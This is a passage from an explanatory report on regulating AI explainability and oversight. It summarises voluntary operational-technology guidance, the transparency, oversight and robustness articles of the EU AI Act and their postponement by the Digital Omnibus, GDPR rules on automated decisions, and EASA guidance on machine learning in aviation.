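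The guidance, which is voluntary, is more cautious about explanation. It warns that opacity makes faults harder to diagnose, lengthens recovery and complicates audits, and it encourages operators to try interpretable models or explanation tools where possible. But it says that whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology is an open question.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and asks for both kinds of protection in systems it classes as high-risk:

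| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system must be suitably accurate and withstand errors and faults, for which backup systems are one option |
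| 86, right to explanation | People seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these articles requires developers to trace an output through a network's weights. Article 86 concerns decisions that organisations make with a system's help, so a bank would have to explain why it refused a loan, but not the arithmetic inside its model. Its right to an explanation covers listed uses such as credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure, where a decision about a pump or a power line rarely concerns one person's rights.

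The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2, 2027.

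An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by automated systems. Rudin points out that it is unclear whether any explanation an organisation gives for such a decision has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024 for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA began consulting on more formal rules in November 2025. The guidance separates the explanations a crew needs during a flight from those that engineers and accident investigators need. It also allows for cases where developers cannot open the "black box" far enough. The remaining risk then has to be reduced by other means, such as monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional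 backup.
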